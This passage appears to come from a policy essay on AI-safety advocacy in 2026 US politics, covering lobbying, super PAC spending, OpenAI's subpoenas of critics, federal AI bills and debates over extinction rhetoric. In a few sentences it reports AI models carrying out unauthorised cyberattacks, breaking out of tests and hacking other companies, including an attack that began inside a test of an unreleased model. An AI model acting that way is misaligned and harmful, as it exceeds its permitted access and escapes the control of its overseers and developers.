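Only part of the $130 million went towards fighting regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has been outspending OpenAI, and in spring 2026 it lobbied on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could help them cooperate on safety.

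Access to the president may be worth more than any of this spending. On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made an agreement at the White House. According to Infobae, they promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding. A company that opposes legislation can now say it has already agreed to audits.

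### Does the richer side win?

Political scientists have found less evidence that money wins policy fights than most people would expect. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. Each side's resources, such as money and staff, were only weakly related to the outcome. Which side wanted to keep the existing policy mattered much more. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed by the end.

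This is partly because lobbying coalitions are mixed, often with rich organisations on both sides. The wealthy also won many of the earlier fights that shaped existing policy, and they don't need to spend heavily to change laws that suit them.

The 2025 fight over state AI laws fits this well. The large technology companies were trying to change the law, and they lost to opponents who were defending it. But no federal law stops anyone from building superintelligence, so anyone who wants a federal ban has to change the law, and the companies can win by delaying. NDTV Profit quotes a spokesman for the industry's main election group who pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

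Advocates of a ban on superintelligence and automated AI research would probably also have fewer rich allies than the groups behind California's SB 53. Anthropic supported that law, which mostly required things the company already did. A ban would restrict every leading company and give them all a reason to oppose it together.

Baumgartner and colleagues studied only issues that lobbyists were already working on, so they could have missed issues that money had kept off the agenda.

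Money seems to help people get a meeting with someone senior. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned each office a request that described the supporters either as donors or only as constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request mentioned donors.

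The experiment measured access but not what lawmakers did afterwards. Lobbyists' office meetings didn't measurably change lawmakers' positions in the trials by Camp and colleagues or by Grose and colleagues, so a donor's meeting may also achieve little. But it matters who attends, because a chief of staff can decide that an office will work on a bill, while the legislative assistants and correspondents Orpheus mostly met could only pass his ideas to more senior staff. A US charity can't get this kind of access by donating, because it isn't allowed to give to candidates.

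### The 2026 midterms

Two super PAC networks with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light rules and federal preemption of state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

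By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these figures. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That total covers only House and Senate races, so it leaves out the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

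Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time (41 of 48) and Public First's 59%. These rates are very little evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. As an invented example, if 40 of its candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50% chance, it could expect about 43 wins even if its advertisements had no effect. It could therefore have won 41 races without its money making any difference.

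Leading the Future did worse in closer races. WIRED found that most of its candidates in competitive races lost, as relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its allies' biggest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats did well nationally, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes both networks as having largely stayed out of the general election. It is unclear whether the money narrowed or widened Graham's loss.

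A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing a candidate who is certain to win still makes sense for a donor who wants access, since that candidate will be in Congress next year and may remember who helped.

Support from Leading the Future doesn't guarantee agreement with its donors, though. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" on AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican it backed for governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

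The winners also did not necessarily get a mandate on AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not learn the candidate's views on AI from either one.

### One primary in Manhattan

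The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in June 2026. He lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him.

The industry could present Bores's defeat as a warning to anyone thinking of writing an AI law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, told WIRED that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". But the side that spent less won, which suggests money didn't decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores probably didn't gain the industry a vote in Congress.

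After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation because OpenAI's employees strongly objected. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

None of this shows that the threat failed. A state legislator who decided not to sponsor a bill after watching the Bores race wouldn't appear in any count of wins and losses. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He is probably right for now, given how unpopular AI was in November. Money may matter more when committees are settling the details of a bill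 and voters are paying less attention.

### Is safety advocacy a company's lobbying in disguise?

Critics say the campaign for AI regulation serves rich donors and Anthropic. Space Daily reports that David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. For example, a $5 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would ruin a start-up with $10 million, so the big company might welcome a law requiring one.

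Anthropic has paid for some of the advocacy. Scripps News reports that the company provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic much like OpenAI and Andreessen, as one of a few donors trying to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies.

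Anthropic doesn't allow Public First Action to spend the company's money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own, according to Sledge. The restriction may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

Public First Action replies that the public is on its side. Polls do show broad support for AI safety measures, but a popular law can still favour one company. The laws' requirements are a better defence, since SB 53's main duties fall on Anthropic and spare start-ups. Anthropic may still benefit a little, because complying with a law that requires what it already does is easier for it than for a more careless rival.

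The charge of regulatory capture makes even less sense against ControlAI, because its bill would criminalise much of what Anthropic hopes to do, and companies don't usually try to get their own research banned.

Conservatives have made a similar complaint about advocacy in the states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, and that the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors. The group answered that it supports legislators in both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wants responsible guardrails, which doesn't address the question about donors. Groups that ask AI companies to be more open should name their own large donors, and a Republican legislator in Nebraska has good reason to ask for those names before sponsoring their bill.

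### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also used a lawsuit to find out who was behind its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. In 2025, while fighting the case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plans, legally demanding documents or testimony.

One OpenAI subpoena went to Encode, a sponsor of SB 53 with about three staff. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said Musk didn't fund Encode.

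Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

Kwon's argument is a reasonable basis for asking about Musk's funding, since Musk runs a competing AI company. It doesn't justify asking for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another group that received a subpoena, said he would happily have answered a simple question about Musk's funding. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

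The subpoena didn't stop SB 53 from becoming law, but a group of three people can't easily spare the time or the legal fees. Staffers may also be less frank with an advocate if they think a company's lawyers could read their emails, and an advocate who helps draft bills depends on that frankness.

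## Should advocates speak of extinction and ask for a ban, or ask for less?

Before a briefing, an advocate has to decide how plainly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. The 2023 extinction statement named the risk of extinction but requested nothing specific. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind", but called for independent monitors inside AI companies, not a ban. ControlAI speaks of extinction and asks for a ban.

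### The bills before Congress

The table shows four of the most far-reaching federal proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department has written safety rules | In committee in both chambers |
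| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and binding safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits | Proposed changes to a bill introduced in July |

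According to The Standard, the bill proposing the ban defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. Anyone who recklessly broke certain parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The pause would affect companies sooner than the ban. It would cover any AI trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold the new department would adjust every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover most of what the leading companies now sell. Companies could apparently keep offering models they had already released, but couldn't train, modify or fine-tune them. If applied literally, that rule would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

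*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

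Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. ControlAI wants that ban too, among other measures, so the strongest of the "smaller" requests now includes part of the largest one.

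None of these bills will pass easily. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Ending a Senate debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, overriding the veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says the votes to overcome a veto "aren't quite there yet".

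The ban is the least likely proposal to become law. The Los Angeles Times said in September that it was unlikely to pass, and the Democrats' victory improves its chances of getting a hearing much more than its chances of becoming law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his, which he plans to do in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

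### The case for saying "extinction"

The simplest argument for bluntness is honesty. If an advocate fears extinction but talks about fraud, the lawmaker may support a good law against fraud and think nothing more is needed. The lawmaker may also feel deceived on learning what the advocate believed. García Martínez gives every party the same message partly for this reason. Consistency is also practical for a group whose private emails a company might subpoena.

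Bluntness has also done advocates less harm than people expected. More than 100 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement, although staffers and MPs had predicted that the word "extinction" would put everyone off. The signatures show that lawmakers could accept the word, but not that they would accept a ban. After the summer's hacking incidents, however, more than 70 parliamentarians did ask for one.

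The word "extinction" is also less shocking than it was, because people who build AI use similar language. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. An advocate who describes the risk more vaguely than the head of an AI company will seem badly informed or evasive.

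Miotti argues for a ban because slowing down the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. If nobody can control such a system, a slower route still leads to it. Casar made much the same reply when Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November. Amodei's ideas included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, but he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

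Miotti's claim is too strong, because a delay is useful if researchers spend it learning to control AI or governments spend it negotiating. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's own plan, would use a 20-year halt for both.

Other people who fear catastrophe openly ask for a delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until about 2040 if the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Axios' *First look* quotes one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, saying it is good to recommend "what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a sound rule for a research group, but an advocate with 30 minutes of a staffer's time also has to consider what the office can do this year.

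### The case for asking for less

The best argument for smaller requests is that some of them have Republican sponsors. On 10 November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a lawmaker can support the bill without having an opinion on superintelligence.

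Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran want companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, hopes to pass their AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

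Small laws can also give governments skills they would need to enforce a large one. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Monitoring wouldn't stop a company from automating its research, but a government that couldn't measure that research would have trouble banning it.

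Modest requests also depend less on forecasts. An advocate asking for an emergency ban will almost certainly have to say when superintelligence will arrive, but one asking for audits needn't. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is an even chance that an advocate is well informed. A well-informed advocate's dated warnings come true half the time, and an ill-informed one's come true one time in ten. The lawmaker's confidence that the advocate is well informed should fall from 50% to 36% after one failed warning, and to 24% after two. These numbers are invented, but a missed date would probably reduce an advocate's credibility without destroying it. Advocates can limit the damage by giving probabilities instead of deadlines.

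However, a bill small enough to pass may not cover the danger. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that companies offer to others, and its incident rules exclude anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. As written, the bill might not have covered it, because the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Alex Sobel's shutdown clause in Britain had a similar gap.

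The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

A weak law can also prevent a stronger one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could end the opportunity for regulation. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft that became the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but Bullock thought it would do more harm than good because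 it overrode so many state laws.

So how much advocates ask for may matter less than whether the law would leave room for something stronger. An audit requirement that overrides no other laws is a gain even for someone who wants a ban, but it would be a bad trade if states had to give up their power to stop dangerous releases in return. By this test, the December bills look much better than the summer ones.

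States may also be able to grant fairly large requests sooner. California's governor has recommended shutdown powers, independent evaluators and a limit on the computing power companies can use for AI research done by AI. Wiblin reports that the incoming governor has promised to follow through. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses.

An advocate can support such measures and still say that only a ban would be enough. ControlAI refuses to back measures that don't address extinction, but it could back the SAFE AI Act under that policy, because the bill's limits on automated research address extinction directly. Opposing the bill because it isn't a ban would be a mistake.

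### The critics of extinction talk

Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, addressed the same Senate forum on doomsday scenarios as Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Omaar criticised the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that year, and argued that such language is deliberately polarising and makes scientists look arrogant before anyone has examined the evidence.

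Omaar compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Halting physics research over that possibility would have been misguided. But since experts disagreed about the risk from AI and policymakers couldn't tell who was right, Omaar suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

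The advice about religious language is good, and an advocate can follow it while still saying "extinction". The comparison with the collider is weaker. Physicists had a strong reason to think the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence that superintelligence would be safe. The collider's operators also said it was safe, while several heads of AI companies say their technology might not be.

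Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but argues that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms because superintelligence is remote. Its evidence includes a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research at the level of a normal human technician.

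That forecast is now out of date. By the end of 2026 the leading models were solving complex problems on their own and writing their companies' internal code, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute thought that self-improving AI had come much closer. Brookings had also written that building generally intelligent AI would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on controlling it. If the technology is no longer remote, the article's own reasoning supports acting now.

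*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

This is a good answer as far as public opinion goes, but parliamentary time is scarcer than public concern. Some measures, such as incident reporting and liability, would address both catastrophic risk and the harm AI is already doing, while a ban on superintelligence would do little for people being harmed now.

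### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Some advocates hope that a demand for a ban will make audits look reasonable. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when the more extreme part of a movement changes how people see the moderate part.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

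Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Although its description hadn't changed, the moderate group looked less radical by contrast, and people identified with it more. Radical aims didn't have this effect.

This counts against the theory that asking for a ban helps people who ask for audits. ControlAI's aim is radical, but its tactics are emails, meetings and draft bills. The experiment also gives no reason to adopt harsher tactics, since it measured support for the moderate group and not for the cause as a whole. In an earlier study, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague found that extreme protests reduce support for the movements that use them.

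Legislative bargaining might still work differently from opinions in an online survey. A lawmaker who faces a serious push for a ban could offer audits as a compromise. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are consistent with this, since they appeared after the Sanders and Casar bill and go further than the original FRONTIER Act. But Jacob Coxon's resignation and the midterm elections also happened between July and December, and either could explain the change.

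In New York, though, California's SB 53 weakened the RAISE Act more than strong demands strengthened it. Negotiators can cite a demand for a ban, but an existing law is easier to copy.

### Could a warning speed up the race?

A government that learns how powerful AI may become might decide to build it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one.

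An invented example shows when a warning could have this effect. Two governments each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If it stays under control, a country that builds it alone gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build it, neither gains. If it escapes control, both lose 100. The table shows the average result for our country at two levels of risk.

| Who builds it | 5% chance of losing control | 25% chance of losing control |
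|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −25 |
| Only our country | +4.5 | −17.5 |
| Only the other country | −14.5 | −32.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% risk, our country does better by building whatever the other government does. Above about 9%, it does better by holding back if the other government also holds back. But if the other government builds, our country still does slightly better by building even at a 25% risk, because its payoff is −25 rather than −32.5.

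A warning about losing control therefore isn't enough to stop a race. Each government also needs a reason to believe the other will stop, such as inspections. The example slightly understates the case for caution, because a race would probably make an accident more likely and the table leaves that out.

Talking about AI's power makes building it look more attractive. If the gain from building alone were 50 instead of 10, holding back would make sense only if the risk of losing control exceeded a third. An advocate who spends most of a briefing on what superintelligence could do and mentions the control problem at the end may leave the lawmaker keener to build it.

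The Trump administration shows that a government can adopt advocates' vocabulary without accepting their warning. In September, Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", but he continued to resist new rules on the industry. Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of disaster, seems to have accepted more of the warning. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

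Advocates' warnings probably do little to speed up the race now, because AI companies constantly tell governments how powerful AI is and have much better access to them. If advocates stayed silent, governments would still learn about superintelligence, but from people who want to build it. The danger of speeding up the race was greater in 2023, when fewer officials had thought about the subject, and it may still be real in countries with no leading AI company.

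Sanders's answer to the race is a treaty with China, like the one Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Miotti would use deterrence to back up a treaty. That could reassure Congress that a ban wouldn't be one-sided, but Beijing might see the deterrence as an attempt to keep China behind, which would give it another reason to hurry.

### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic cause?

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and gained a popular issue. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants them to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Neither the ban nor the MONITOR Act has a Republican lead sponsor.

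The FRONTIER Act has become less bipartisan. Its original version had three sponsors from each party, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Republican Jay Obernolte, who wrote it with Trahan, hasn't formally joined the new version. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress might combine his AI bills for a vote in December.

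But the worry still crosses party lines. Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, helps lead the new House caucus on AI safety and has urged his party to answer voters' fears with safeguards that still let America move fast. In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require testing and that named loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the dangers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Steve Bannon and Sanders attended the same conference on AI in September.

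The parties seem to be dividing more over remedies than over the danger. Republicans who want to regulate AI mostly favour testing, shutdown powers and national security reviews. They find it harder to accept a new federal department and a pause on models that companies already sell. ControlAI's draft ban, which would not restrict AI for defence and commerce, might suit some of them better than Sanders's bill.

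Other complaints about AI may be more partisan than the fear of losing control of it. In a September poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. An advocate who adds electricity and water use to a briefing on superintelligence may please Democratic offices but make Republican ones suspicious.

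Advocates can describe the same danger and the same bill to both parties, and let legislators explain their support to their own voters. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, shows the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act supporting one text for somewhat different reasons. Jacobs stresses that companies' models have broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy wants clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

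The new majority's investigations may make cross-party work harder. Democrats plan to examine Nvidia, chip exports to China and Trump's dealings with the company. Some Republicans are angry about the exports too, but if most AI hearings focus on the president, other Republicans will have a reason to stay away. Advocates would do well to recruit more Republican sponsors before the hearings begin, since even a bill Trump was willing to sign would need four Republican votes in the Senate.
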